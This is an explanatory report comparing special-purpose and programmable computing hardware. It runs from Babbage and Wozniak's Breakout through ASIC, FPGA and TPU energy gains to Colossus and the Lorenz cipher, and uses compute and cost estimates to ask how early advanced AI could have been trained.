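# Fixed-function and general-purpose computing, and how early advanced AI could have been built

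## Fixed-function machines, programmable machines and the question of feasibility

A *fixed-function machine* has circuits built for one task and must be rewired or rebuilt to do another. A *general-purpose computer* can carry out any computation when given a program for it, within the limits of its memory and the time available. A *special-purpose machine* is more broadly any machine designed for one class of task, whether wholly fixed or partly programmable.

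The distinction is older than electronics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned a machine of each kind in the nineteenth century. His Difference Engine was designed only to produce mathematical tables. His Analytical Engine was to take instructions from punched cards and choose its next step based on earlier results, which would have made it a general-purpose computer. He did not complete either machine at full scale.

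Engineers still build both fixed-function and programmable machines. A machine built for one task can run faster than a programmable computer made from the same parts, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but it is useless once nobody needs that task done. This trade-off also matters when estimating the year in which somebody could first have afforded to build a modern AI system, and how much earlier that would have been with circuits made for the job. Such systems consist largely of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times, and the price of arithmetic has fallen for some eighty years.

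### One game, built twice

Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, made the same video game both ways. In 1975 he designed a prototype of *Breakout* for the arcade company Atari. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. The prototype had no program. Chips wired together drew the picture, moved the ball and kept the score, so every rule of the game required parts. Wozniak told Edwards (2007), in *Woz Was Here*, that Atari's games needed 150 to 200 chips at the time and that he had incentives to get this one below 50. At one point he saw that he might save half a chip by moving the score from the bottom of the screen to the top. According to Classic Arcade Museum's *Game History*, the board that Atari sold from 1976 had a completely different design, although the game on the screen was almost identical.

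Wozniak then wrote the game as a program for the Apple II home computer in BASIC, a simple language. *The Apple II System Description* (Wozniak, 1977) includes photographs of a paddle-and-wall game at successive stages of development. He told Hanson (2013), in *How Steve Wozniak’s Breakout Defined Apple’s Future*, that he could now change the colours, the shape of the paddle or the speed of the ball by typing a command. The circuit version had taken him four days without sleep. This comparison slightly favours the program, since he already knew the game by then and had given the Apple II paddle inputs and a speaker with *Breakout* in mind.

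He had not known whether BASIC would be fast enough, but it was. Moving a ball around a screen is easy for a processor that performs a million steps a second, and the program could run slower than the circuit as long as it kept up with the player.

### From hardwired circuits to ordinary processors

Most real machines fall somewhere between the *Breakout* board and the Apple II. Some early electronic computers could change task, but only when an operator moved plugs and switches by hand. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking machine, and the American ENIAC of 1945 both worked this way. This manual setup matters more than what the machines are called, which writers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ENIAC "far from general-purpose", while MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* describes it as the first programmable,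 electronic, general-purpose digital computer.

An *application-specific integrated circuit* (ASIC) is a chip designed for one use. Its maker has to pay a *one-off design cost*, for designing the chip and preparing its manufacture, before selling the first copy. *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices*, an annotated catalogue of codebreaking hardware, lists a well-known machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built around custom chips in 1998 for under $250,000. It found keys of the DES cipher in a few days by trying one after another. An ASIC can still be programmable, because the term describes only what a chip is for. Some ASICs have a single function, while others, such as Google's *tensor processing unit* (TPU) for machine learning, run programs within their class of task.

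A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture by loading a new configuration. It is slower than an ASIC, but its design can be changed without making a new chip. The same catalogue includes CAIRN 2, an FPGA machine that ran for 30 days on one stage of factoring a 423-bit number.

The *graphics processing unit* (GPU) is fully programmable and is best at doing many similar calculations at once. Manufacturers first made it for drawing images. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now widely used to train and run AI models. An ordinary processor, such as a laptop's main chip, has far fewer arithmetic units but handles almost any sequence of instructions well.

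The *specialisation gain* is the benefit of giving up flexibility, measured as how many times more of a given task a special-purpose machine does than a general-purpose one of the same date and cost (or the same energy, where stated). Engineers often express large gains in *orders of magnitude*, each a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude make a factor of 1,000. In codebreaking, according to *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices*, special hardware often cuts costs by several orders of magnitude, which can make an infeasible problem feasible. The paper catalogues machines that somebody thought worth proposing, so it will lean towards large gains, but it also includes failures. Quasimodo, a factoring machine, never worked properly, and efficient general-purpose computers made it pointless.

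### Why a program can replace a circuit

Wozniak could move his game from chips to software because of a general property of digital computers, which the mathematician Alan Turing explained in 1950. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* divides a computer into a store, an executive unit that performs single operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store as numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and put the result in 4302", where 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions make the machine jump to a different instruction if a certain position holds zero, which lets it repeat steps or choose between them.

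His argument for universality starts from a toy. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. Three positions and two lever settings make six combinations, so a table with six entries, each giving the next position, describes the movement completely. A second, shorter table gives the positions in which the lamp is on. Now put both tables into a computer's store, with a program that looks up the right entry at each step. The computer's output will follow the lamp exactly. Any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states has a table like this, though usually a gigantic one, and a computer that can imitate all such machines is *universal*. (Devices that work with continuous quantities such as voltages fall outside the exact argument. A digital computer can still approximate them closely.)

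Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design new machines for new computations, provided that a computer has enough storage, works fast enough and is programmed afresh for each machine it imitates. So a fixed-function machine cannot compute anything that a program could not compute in principle. It can only produce the same answer faster, with less energy or for less money. These differences can be large even between two universal machines. Turing estimated that Babbage's Analytical Engine would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of his day, itself one of the slower models.

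### Measuring the work

Time, energy and cost all depend on how much arithmetic a task needs. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *FLOP/s* measures how many of these a machine performs per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of national competition in AI, compares the two to a stock and a flow. They are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" can mean either. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) for one day of 86,400 seconds performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

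Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training sets those strengths, the model's *parameters*, by running through many examples and correcting errors. *Training compute* is the total number of operations this takes. *Inference* is running the trained model to get an answer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research institute that tracks AI models, explains a rule of thumb for the arithmetic. Passing one example forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. Hence:

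training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × examples × passes through the data

For a language model, each example is a *token*, a word or part of a word. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

The same number can also be estimated from the hardware. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model Image GPT, for roughly 2,500 GPU-days on a chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. No training run reaches peak speed, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. At 30%, the estimate for iGPT-L is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

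A machine is limited by both its *memory capacity*, the amount of data it can hold, and its *memory bandwidth*, the amount it can move between memory and processor each second. Turing put the Manchester machine's capacity at about 165,000 bits. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version. At 16 bits each, they fill 3 gigabytes, the capacity of some 145,000 Manchester machines. To produce one token for one user, a conventional computer has to fetch practically all of those parameters from memory. With a bandwidth of 3 gigabytes per second, it would therefore produce at most about one token per second, however fast its arithmetic. Estimates based only on FLOP/s thus tend to overstate what old machines could do.

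### What "feasible" can mean

The weakest claim of feasibility is that a system could have been built from the parts available at the time. Universality makes this claim nearly trivial, because vacuum tubes can do the arithmetic of a modern language model, given enough tubes and enough time. ENIAC managed about 500 FLOP/s, and at that speed 10²⁶ operations would take roughly six million billion years.

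A more useful meaning of "feasible" is that some government or large firm of the time could have paid for the computation. MIT FutureTech estimated what 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at several dates. With machines like ENIAC, it would cost about 9 billion trillion of today's dollars, roughly 70 million times the present world economy. With Titan, the leading American supercomputer of 2012, it would cost about $12 billion, which a state or one of the very largest companies could have paid. With rented chips in 2026, it would cost about $105 million. Even at the Titan price, the computation would be slow. At the 25% utilisation in the estimate, it would take one Titan about 470 years, or 67 Titans their whole seven-year working life.

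The hardest test of feasibility is whether people who did not yet know the method could have built advanced AI. MIT FutureTech reasonably excludes algorithms and data from its prices. A government with $12 billion to spend in 2012 would not have known what to build, because researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, until 2017. A *hindsight algorithm* is a method discovered later that a historical estimate assumes was already known.

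Unless otherwise noted, this report uses *technically feasible* in the second sense, meaning that a machine could have been built with the parts of the time, at a cost some government or firm of the time could have met, assuming the method was known. This sense relies on the recorded speeds and prices of old hardware rather than on conjecture about what researchers might have discovered under other circumstances. The resulting dates are early, because anybody who also had to find the method would have needed longer.

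### Three targets

How early a machine could have been built also depends on what it is supposed to do. The easiest of the three targets is a text generator at the level of GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs but often drifted off topic. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* gives only an upper bound of 10²³ FLOP for GPT-2's training compute.

The middle target is a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that MIT FutureTech uses for Anthropic's Claude Opus. A table of estimates titled *Compute-intensive models* gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The target is therefore about five times GPT-4 and a little over a fifth of Grok-3. Developers often don't disclose these numbers, and the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates its own figure for GPT-4 as speculative, a label it uses when the true value could be about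 30 times higher or lower, although its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* treats the original GPT-4 as known to exceed 10²⁵. The target fixes the amount of arithmetic but not the model's ability, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same 10²⁶ operations.

The third is a human-level system, one that could do roughly the intellectual work that people do. Nobody knows what it requires. Turing guessed that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would converse by text well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes. GPT-2's parameters alone take up 24 times that much storage, but this does not refute him, since a better method might need less. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a forum post, says "I don't know" but gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming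 PC of January 2023 would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. Those odds are one person's judgement and cover only running the system, and training it could take far more computation.

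## Why hardware built for one task is faster, and where the advantage ends

A programmed processor can do the work of any fixed circuit, as Turing argued, but it also does a lot of extra work. Special hardware gains most of its advantage by skipping that work.

### Adding two numbers

To add two numbers, a processor first *fetches* an instruction from a *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip. It then *decodes* the instruction, working out from the bits that it calls for an addition and where the numbers are. It reads the numbers from *registers*, a few dozen storage places close to the arithmetic circuits. Most modern processors work on several instructions at once, so they also schedule each one, checking that its inputs are ready and that an adder is free. After these steps, the processor adds the numbers, writes the sum back to a register and goes on to the next instruction.

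A fixed circuit needs only an adder to add two numbers. Wires bring in the numbers and carry the sum to the part that uses it next. When laying out the wires, the designer decided what to add and where to send the result.

*Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) gives rough figures for this difference in chips with 45-nanometre transistors, which manufacturers began selling in about 2007. The figures are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

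| Step | Processor | Fixed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 25 pJ | none |
| Decode, schedule and other control | about 39 pJ | almost none |
| Read and write registers | 6 pJ | short wires |
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.1 pJ | 0.1 pJ |
| Total | about 70 pJ | under 1 pJ |

The 39 pJ for control is what remains of the 70 pJ after subtracting the other items. On these figures, the processor uses about 700 times as much energy as the addition itself. A real fixed-function circuit would not gain quite that much, because it also needs some storage and a clock signal to keep its parts in step.

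Simpler processors waste less energy, but arithmetic can still be a small share of what they use. In *Efficient Embedded Computing*, Dally, Balfour and colleagues (2008) found that arithmetic took 6% of the energy in a small processor of the kind that goes into phones and cameras. Some of that 6% went to bookkeeping, such as counting how often a loop had run. In *Reducing Instruction-Fetch Energy in RISC-V for Embedded AI Processing* (2026), another small processor ran LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its arithmetic unit took 18% of the energy, and the memory holding the instructions took 40%.

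The energy advantage of an ASIC depends heavily on which processor it is compared with. *Efficient Embedded Computing* puts a well-designed ASIC of its time at 5 pJ per operation, an efficient embedded processor at 250 pJ (50 times as much) and a popular laptop processor at 20,000 pJ (4,000 times as much).

### Four sources of gain

The most obvious advantage of a fixed circuit is that it has no instructions to handle. This mostly saves energy and may save little time. In the LeNet-5 experiment, the researchers gave their processor a small extra memory that held 32 instructions, so it could repeat a short loop without going back to the main instruction memory each time. The better of their two versions avoided 83% of the fetches from main instruction memory and cut total energy by 35.5%, but the network ran only 3.4% faster. A processor normally fetches the next instruction while it carries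 out the current one, so avoiding those fetches hardly shortens the job. A fixed circuit also saves space on the chip. Control takes up about 30% of one modern Intel processor core but only 2% of Google's second TPU, which leaves more room for arithmetic.

The second gain comes from using that room for many units that work at once. A processor core might do a few additions per clock tick, but a fixed circuit can have thousands of adders if the task has thousands of independent additions. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) attribute most of the speed of special hardware to this kind of parallel work. Darwin, their machine for piecing together DNA sequences, ran one task up to 15,000 times faster than an ordinary processor. They add that most applications need changes before they can run this fast, so such a speedup can come partly from a reworked method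 as well as from the circuits.

Programmable chips can use parallelism too. Many processors have instructions that apply one operation to a row of numbers, which is called *SIMD* (single instruction, multiple data), and GPUs rely on the same principle. If one instruction with 70 pJ of overhead performs 16 additions, the overhead falls to about 4.4 pJ per addition. With 256 additions it would fall to about 0.3 pJ if the overhead per instruction stayed the same, but in practice that overhead grows because wider instructions read and write more data.

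Shorter number formats are the third source of the advantage. A processor offers a few standard sizes, usually 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, while a designer of fixed hardware can choose any size that is accurate enough for the task. In Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 pJ, multiplying two 16-bit ones takes 1.1 pJ, and adding two 8-bit whole numbers takes only 0.03 pJ. An 8-bit whole-number adder can also be 38 times smaller than a 16-bit floating-point adder. Halving the length of the numbers also lets a machine move twice as many of them per second to and from memory through the same wires. Shorter formats are less accurate, however, so they don't suit every task.

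The last gain comes from keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits. Reading a number from a small cache takes about 10 pJ, and from a large one about 100 pJ. Reading from DRAM, the main memory on separate chips, takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, at least 13,000 times as much as a 32-bit addition. A circuit that fetches a number once and uses it many times can avoid most of this energy use.

One design that does so is the *systolic array*, a grid of small units that each multiply and add. To multiply two tables of numbers, the machine first loads one table into the grid, one number per unit. The other table's numbers then enter from the side and move one unit along at each tick. Every unit multiplies the passing number by the one it holds, adds the result to a running total from its neighbour above, and passes the new total down. In a grid of 256 by 256 units, each number that enters takes part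 in 256 multiplications before it leaves. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) says that such a grid lets Google's TPUs use fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold. Engineers proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, long before Google built TPUs.

### Taking a video encoder apart

These gains depend on each other. For instance, fetching one instruction for 256 operations is useless if the machine can't supply 256 pairs of numbers. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues converted a general-purpose design into a specialized one step by step to show how the gains work together.

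The task was compressing high-definition video into the H.264 format. An encoder saves space by describing a block of the picture as a shifted copy of a block in an earlier picture, so most of its work is searching for good matches. It compares two blocks pixel by pixel, adds up the differences, then shifts one block slightly and repeats the comparison. On the starting design, which had four ordinary processors, this search and its refinement used 92% of the energy. One frame needed about 8.6 billion instructions at 140 pJ each, or 1.2 joules. An ASIC could do the same job with one five-hundredth of the energy.

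According to Hameed and colleagues, removing instruction handling alone would have closed little of this gap, improving energy efficiency by less than a third. Even removing everything except the arithmetic units would have cut energy use only by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 25 came from the arithmetic itself. Ordinary units compute addresses as well as pixels, use circuits sized for large numbers on small ones, and perform as separate steps many operations that an ASIC can combine.

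The team then made two rounds of changes. In the first, they added SIMD units that handled up to 18 numbers per instruction, let the processors carry out two or three operations at once, and merged common sequences of instructions. Many commercial processors have similar features. The encoder became 14 times faster and 10 times more energy-efficient, but overhead still used about 90% of its energy.

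In the second round, the researchers built units for each part of the encoder. The block-matching unit compared 256 pairs of pixels in one clock cycle, so a single instruction now started hundreds of operations. The pixels came from special storage that could shift a whole image sideways, up or down in one cycle, so those already loaded could be reused in the next comparison.

| Design | Energy compared with an ASIC | Operations per instruction |
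|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary processors | about 500 times | about 1 |
| With SIMD and merged instructions | about 50 times | roughly 10–20 |
| With units built for the encoder | about 3 times | up to hundreds |

The final design was still a processor that could run other programs, but most of them would have run no faster than before. Hameed and colleagues concede that some might say they had just built an ASIC inside a processor. The special units did nearly all the useful work, and each stage of the encoder needed two or three of them.

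The starting gap was so large partly because comparing pixels takes so little energy. Hameed and colleagues estimate that floating-point operations use about ten times as much, so the same overhead is a smaller share of the total. A machine with ten floating-point units working in parallel would already be close to the best possible efficiency for such tasks. The factor of 500 therefore doesn't apply to scientific calculations, or to neural networks that use long floating-point numbers. Designers can still make large gains if they find a way to do the same job with small whole numbers.

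A programmable chip can also approach an ASIC's energy efficiency without units built for one particular job. *Efficient Embedded Computing* describes a processor called ELM that kept short loops of instructions in a very small store and the numbers in use next to the arithmetic units. Reading one bit of an instruction from that store took 0.1 pJ, compared with 3.4 pJ from the cache. ELM was 23 times more efficient than a conventional embedded processor. It used 1.5 to 3 times as much energy as ASICs on several small tasks, such as filtering a signal or encrypting data, which repeat a few instructions many times. According to the paper, programs on large servers would probably benefit less because they repeat themselves less.

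### The price of rewiring

An FPGA also works without a stream of instructions, but the circuitry that makes it rewirable adds overhead. It stores each small piece of logic as a table of outputs and routes signals through programmable switches. An ASIC uses a few transistors instead of each table and plain wire instead of the switches.

Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared FPGAs with ASICs by building the same set of circuits as each, using 90-nanometre transistors. For circuits made only of basic logic and simple storage, the FPGA version took up 35 times as much chip area on average, was roughly three to four times slower, and used about 14 times as much power while switching. Given the differences in area and speed, a square millimetre of ASIC could do about 100 to 140 times as much work as a square millimetre of FPGA.

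Many FPGAs also contain some fixed parts, such as multipliers and blocks of memory. When the circuits could use these parts, the average difference in area fell to a factor of 18, and Kuon and Rose estimated that it could fall below five for designs that used them heavily. The reduction in area came from making part of the FPGA less flexible, much as Hameed's team had done with their processors, but the speed barely changed.

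### The part that stays slow

A machine that speeds up one part of a job by a factor of a hundred may do very little for the whole. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the remaining part sets a limit, and engineers now write *Amdahl's law* as:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes and special hardware speeds up 90 of them a hundredfold. Those 90 minutes shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the job now takes 10.9 minutes, about 9.2 times faster than before. Infinitely fast hardware for the same 90 minutes would make the job only 10 times faster.

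The same formula applies to energy, as the video encoder shows. Its final stage, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, originally used 1.7% of the energy. If Hameed and colleagues had left this stage unchanged and cut all other energy use to zero, they could have improved efficiency by a factor of 59 at most. They had to redesign it too, but each step in the stage depends on the one before, so extra units working in parallel help little. They cut its energy by a factor of eight, far less than they achieved elsewhere, and it became the largest user of energy.

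The law assumes that the job stays the same. People often use a faster machine for a bigger job, and the part it speeds up may then grow while the rest does not. In that case, a special machine can be more useful than you would expect from its speed-up on the old job.

### Waiting for memory

Special circuits also lose much of their advantage when a task needs new data for almost every operation. For example, a program that adds two very long lists of numbers held in DRAM needs two reads and one write for each addition. At 1,300 pJ each, these three memory accesses use 3,900 pJ. A simple program might use four instructions per addition, with a total overhead of 280 pJ. A perfect circuit would eliminate the 280 pJ but still use the 3,900 pJ, so it would cut total energy by about 7%.

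Special hardware might not be any faster at a task limited by memory bandwidth. Reading two 32-bit numbers from memory, adding them and storing the result moves 12 bytes. A memory that supplies 100 gigabytes per second can support about 8 billion of these additions per second, and a thousand extra adders would not raise that rate. Memory bandwidth limited GPT-2 in the same way. Special hardware can help with such a task only if it also has faster memory, or enough memory on the chip to hold the data.

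Multiplying two large tables is much better suited to special hardware. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000, the machine has to read 2 million numbers and write another million, but it performs about 2 billion operations, or almost 700 for every number moved. A task's *arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. Extra arithmetic units speed up a task with high intensity, provided that the machine keeps the data close to them. If the intensity is low, rearranging the task to reuse more data may help more than any new circuit.

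### Freezing a method

A fixed circuit keeps its original method even after somebody finds a better one. For example, Hameed and colleagues mention video-encoding techniques that search up to ten times faster by testing only some of the possible matches. A programmer can add such a shortcut in a software update, but the owner of a chip wired to test every match would need a new chip. Even with simplified methods that made its compression 20% worse, though, one heavily optimised program for an Intel processor used about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC.

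Fixed hardware can also waste space when the task has several variants. *Efficient Embedded Computing* gives the example of a phone that has to work with several kinds of radio network. A hardwired design needs a separate circuit for each network, although the phone uses only one at a time. A programmable chip could use the same circuits for all of them by changing its software. Designing an ASIC also took about two years, so its method was already old when the first phone went on sale. The maker had to recover the one-off design cost before that method became obsolete.

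For decades, general-purpose machines also caught up because transistors improved. According to Hameed and colleagues, each halving of transistor size used to cut the energy of a basic logic step by a factor of eight. Two halvings cut it 64-fold, enough to overcome a 50-fold advantage. A company that kept an ASIC for that long could end up with a worse machine than one that had waited and bought a new processor. This progress slowed sharply after about 2004, which is one reason special hardware has since become more attractive.

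### Better transistors or better design

New special-purpose chips also benefit from better transistors, which can make specialisation look more powerful than it is. Suppose a new chip for some task is 100 times faster than the one its maker sold ten years ago. If better transistors alone would have made the old design 50 times faster, the new design contributed only a factor of two.

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University measured how much of special hardware's improvement came from better transistors and how much from better design in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They used the data sheets of thousands of chips to model what each generation of transistors made possible, then compared the model with the actual progress of special hardware, including video decoders and Bitcoin miners. Most of the improvement came from the transistors. Design contributed more in young fields,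 where engineers were still finding better ways to do the task, but its contribution levelled off in mature ones. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect progress in special hardware to hit a "wall" when transistors stop improving.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared specialized chips with earlier specialized chips, so their result is consistent with the large gaps between processors and ASICs. A designer can remove the instruction handling only once, and further progress depends on better methods and better parts.

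*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) points out that the parts haven't all improved equally. According to a summary of the paper's update of Horowitz's figures by Cadence, a chip-design software company, the energy used per operation fell by a factor of 2.6 on average between 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. Access to memory on the chip improved by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, while access to DRAM improved by a factor of 6.3. Much of the benefit of smaller transistors in those years came from fitting more of them on a chip, which suits specialised hardware because it can use the extra space directly for more arithmetic units.

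### How much a universal machine must lose

Theorists have also studied the cost of generality, and their answer seems at first to be far more favourable to programmable machines. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved a result about *Turing machines*, idealised computers that read and write symbols on long tapes, one step at a time. Take any such machine, with any fixed number of tapes, that finishes a job in *T* steps. A single universal machine with two working tapes can imitate it in at most about

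*c* × *T* × log *T*

steps. The constant *c* depends on the machine being imitated but not on the length of the job. For a job of a billion steps, log *T* is about 30 (using logarithms to base 2), and for a job a thousand times longer it is only about 40.

The universal machine stores all the imitated tapes side by side on one of its own. Hennie and Stearns had it move the symbols so that the ones to be read next are always at the same spot. If it instead ran back and forth between the places the original machine was reading, which can drift far apart, a job of *T* steps could take about *T*² steps. To limit the work of moving symbols, the machine divides the tape into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and leaves spare room in them. Short blocks near the reading spot move often, and long ones far away move rarely. Moving a block of 1,024 symbols takes about a thousand times as much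 work as moving one symbol, but happens only about a thousandth as often. Each block size therefore adds roughly the same average work per step, and a job of *T* steps needs only about log *T* sizes, so the total is about *T* log *T* steps.

The theorem allows gaps like those between processors and ASICs because it places no useful limit on *c*. A processor that uses 700 times as much energy as an adder is worse by a constant factor, and so is one that takes a thousand steps to do what a thousand adders do in one. Hennie and Stearns counted only steps, not energy, chip area or money. Their result limits how fast the overhead can grow as the job gets longer. Ordinary processors do better than the theorem guarantees, since they can go straight to any place in memory without winding a tape. A processor that needs 500 times as much energy as an ASIC to compress one minute of video will need about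 500 times as much for a two-hour film.

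## Codebreaking machines against programmable computers

Codebreakers often repeat one small test millions or billions of times, which suits special-purpose hardware unusually well. People have also attacked the same ciphers with both special-purpose machines and ordinary computers, so the two can be compared directly.

### What Colossus counted

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus to help the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German high command's messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Colossus*, the first one arrived there in January 1944. An improved model with 2,400 vacuum tubes followed in June, and ten machines were in place by the end of the war.

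The messages travelled as teleprinter code, in which each character is five bits, punched as holes or gaps across a paper tape. The German Lorenz machine enciphered a message by adding a second, random-looking character to each one, bit by bit. Two equal bits gave 0 and two different bits gave 1, so adding the same characters again restored the text. Twelve wheels of different lengths produced the extra characters. Five, which the British called chi wheels, turned at every step. Two motor wheels controlled the five psi wheels, which sometimes stood still. Each wheel carried a pattern of pins, which the Germans changed daily by the end of the war, and the operator chose new starting positions for every message. *Breaking the Lorenz cipher* puts the number of possible starting positions at 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 500 million years.

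The mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to test only two wheels at a time, by looking at whether each bit had changed since the previous character. German messages contained many doubled characters, and the psi wheels often stood still, so "no change" was more common than expected by chance. The chi wheels hid this pattern. When the codebreakers subtracted the first two chi wheels from the first two channels, the changes in those channels matched slightly more than half the time if the starting positions were right, and about half the time if they were wrong. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were only 1,271 combinations to test.

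The effect was small. *Colossus* (Sale, 1999), a lecture by the engineer who later rebuilt the machine, gives a frequency of 0.47 where chance would give 0.50. In a message of 10,000 characters, that is a difference of 300 from the expected 5,000, while a wrong setting typically differs by about 50. In a message of 2,000 characters, the difference is only 60, and about five of the 1,271 combinations would do as well by chance. The codebreakers therefore needed long messages and a lot of counting.

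Colossus read a loop of message tape at 5,000 characters per second while rings of tubes generated the wheel patterns. At each character, it combined the chosen bits and added one to a counter if they passed the test. At the end of the loop, it printed the count if it was above a threshold, advanced a wheel and started again. Its predecessor, Heath Robinson, read the wheel patterns from a second tape. The two tapes were hard to keep in step and often tore, and the machine read at most 2,000 characters per second.

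From the second Colossus onwards, the machines could also use five counters to test five positions of one wheel in a single pass. Priestley and Haigh (2019) calculate in *Colossus* that this cut the passes for the first two wheels from 1,271 to 279. The reduction was 4.55-fold rather than fivefold because the wheel tested this way had 41 positions, which is not a multiple of five. For a message of 6,000 characters, Heath Robinson would have needed 64 minutes of reading for these passes. Colossus would have needed 25 minutes testing one position at a time and under six testing five, so parallel testing contributed more than the faster tape.

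ENIAC, a more flexible machine built from similar parts, offers a rough comparison. It had about 18,000 tubes and took 200 microseconds for an addition, the same as the time between two characters on the Colossus tape. Colossus performed up to 100 yes-or-no calculations in that time, according to Sale's *The Colossus Rebuild Project*. If ENIAC had needed just ten steps per character, Colossus would have been ten times faster with less than a seventh of the tubes, or about 75 times the speed per tube.

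### How far it could be reconfigured

Operators of Colossus could set the wheel patterns with pins, choose the logical test with switches and a plugboard, and decide which wheels would step and which scores the typewriter would print. Howard Campaigne, an American codebreaker, called the machine "programmable by means of a switchboard" in his foreword to Flowers's article *Design of Colossus* (1983).

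In *Colossus and Programmability*, Haigh and Priestley (2018) report that they set out to describe how people programmed Colossus and were surprised to conclude that nobody could. The machine always read a character, tested it, counted, stepped its wheels at the end of the loop and repeated. Its settings filled in details of this sequence but could not change it. A count could not influence the next test either, because the counters had no connection back to the testing circuits. ENIAC's operators, by contrast, could set up a new sequence of operations. The dispute over whether Colossus was programmable is partly about what the word means, but the machine's limits were real. It could count, and therefore add clumsily, but it could not do ordinary multiplication. Jack Good, who had worked with Colossus, recalled that a colleague almost got it to multiply, but the calculation would not fit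 between two clock pulses.

Colossus was restricted even more by its simulated wheels, which had the same lengths as the Lorenz wheels and could only be changed by changing the hardware. Priestley and Haigh judge that it would have been almost useless against any other cipher. It was slow even at related jobs. Late in the war, somebody found a way to make it decipher text, one letter per turn of the tape, and an operator might take an hour and a half to get 41 characters. The Robinsons were slower but could compare any two tapes, and the codebreakers kept more of them than Colossi after the war.

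### The contest of 2007

Sale and his team finished a working replica of Colossus in 2007, and the National Museum of Computing celebrated with a contest. On 15 November, a station in Paderborn, Germany, began sending messages enciphered on an original Lorenz machine, and radio amateurs anywhere could try to decipher them before the replica did.

Joachim Schüth, an amateur in Bonn, won with a laptop and software he had written for the contest. He reports in *Software for Codebreaking of the Lorenz SZ42* that when given the wheel patterns, the program found the starting positions of all 12 wheels in 46 seconds on a 1.4 GHz processor. Colossus took three hours and 15 minutes, according to a news report reposted by Packet Storm as *Bletchley's code-breaking effort shortened the war by many months*. Schüth gave the time as three and a half hours in the NetBSD interview *Beating Colossus*. The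 laptop was therefore about 250 to 275 times faster.

The order of finishing is much less informative, because it depended on radio reception. The museum's team used wartime receivers and, as The Register (2007) reported, had no good copy of the signal until 4.30 on Thursday afternoon. By the time they fed the text into Colossus the next morning, Schüth had already submitted his answers. Two blown tubes then delayed them further, according to Computerworld. Schüth spent most of his time turning noisy recordings into clean text.

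In the interview, he also compared the speeds of the two machines. His program processed 1.2 million characters per second:

1,200,000 / 5,000 = 240

1.4 GHz / 240 ≈ 5.8 MHz

Schüth called 5.8 MHz the "equivalent clock" of Colossus and pointed out that many computers were still slower 40 years later. Colossus actually made only 5,000 steps per second, one per character, and did all its tests within that step. The laptop took about 1,170 clock ticks per character, and 5.8 MHz is 5,000 times that number. If Schüth had made his program twice as fast, the equivalent clock would have dropped to 2.9 MHz without any change to Colossus.

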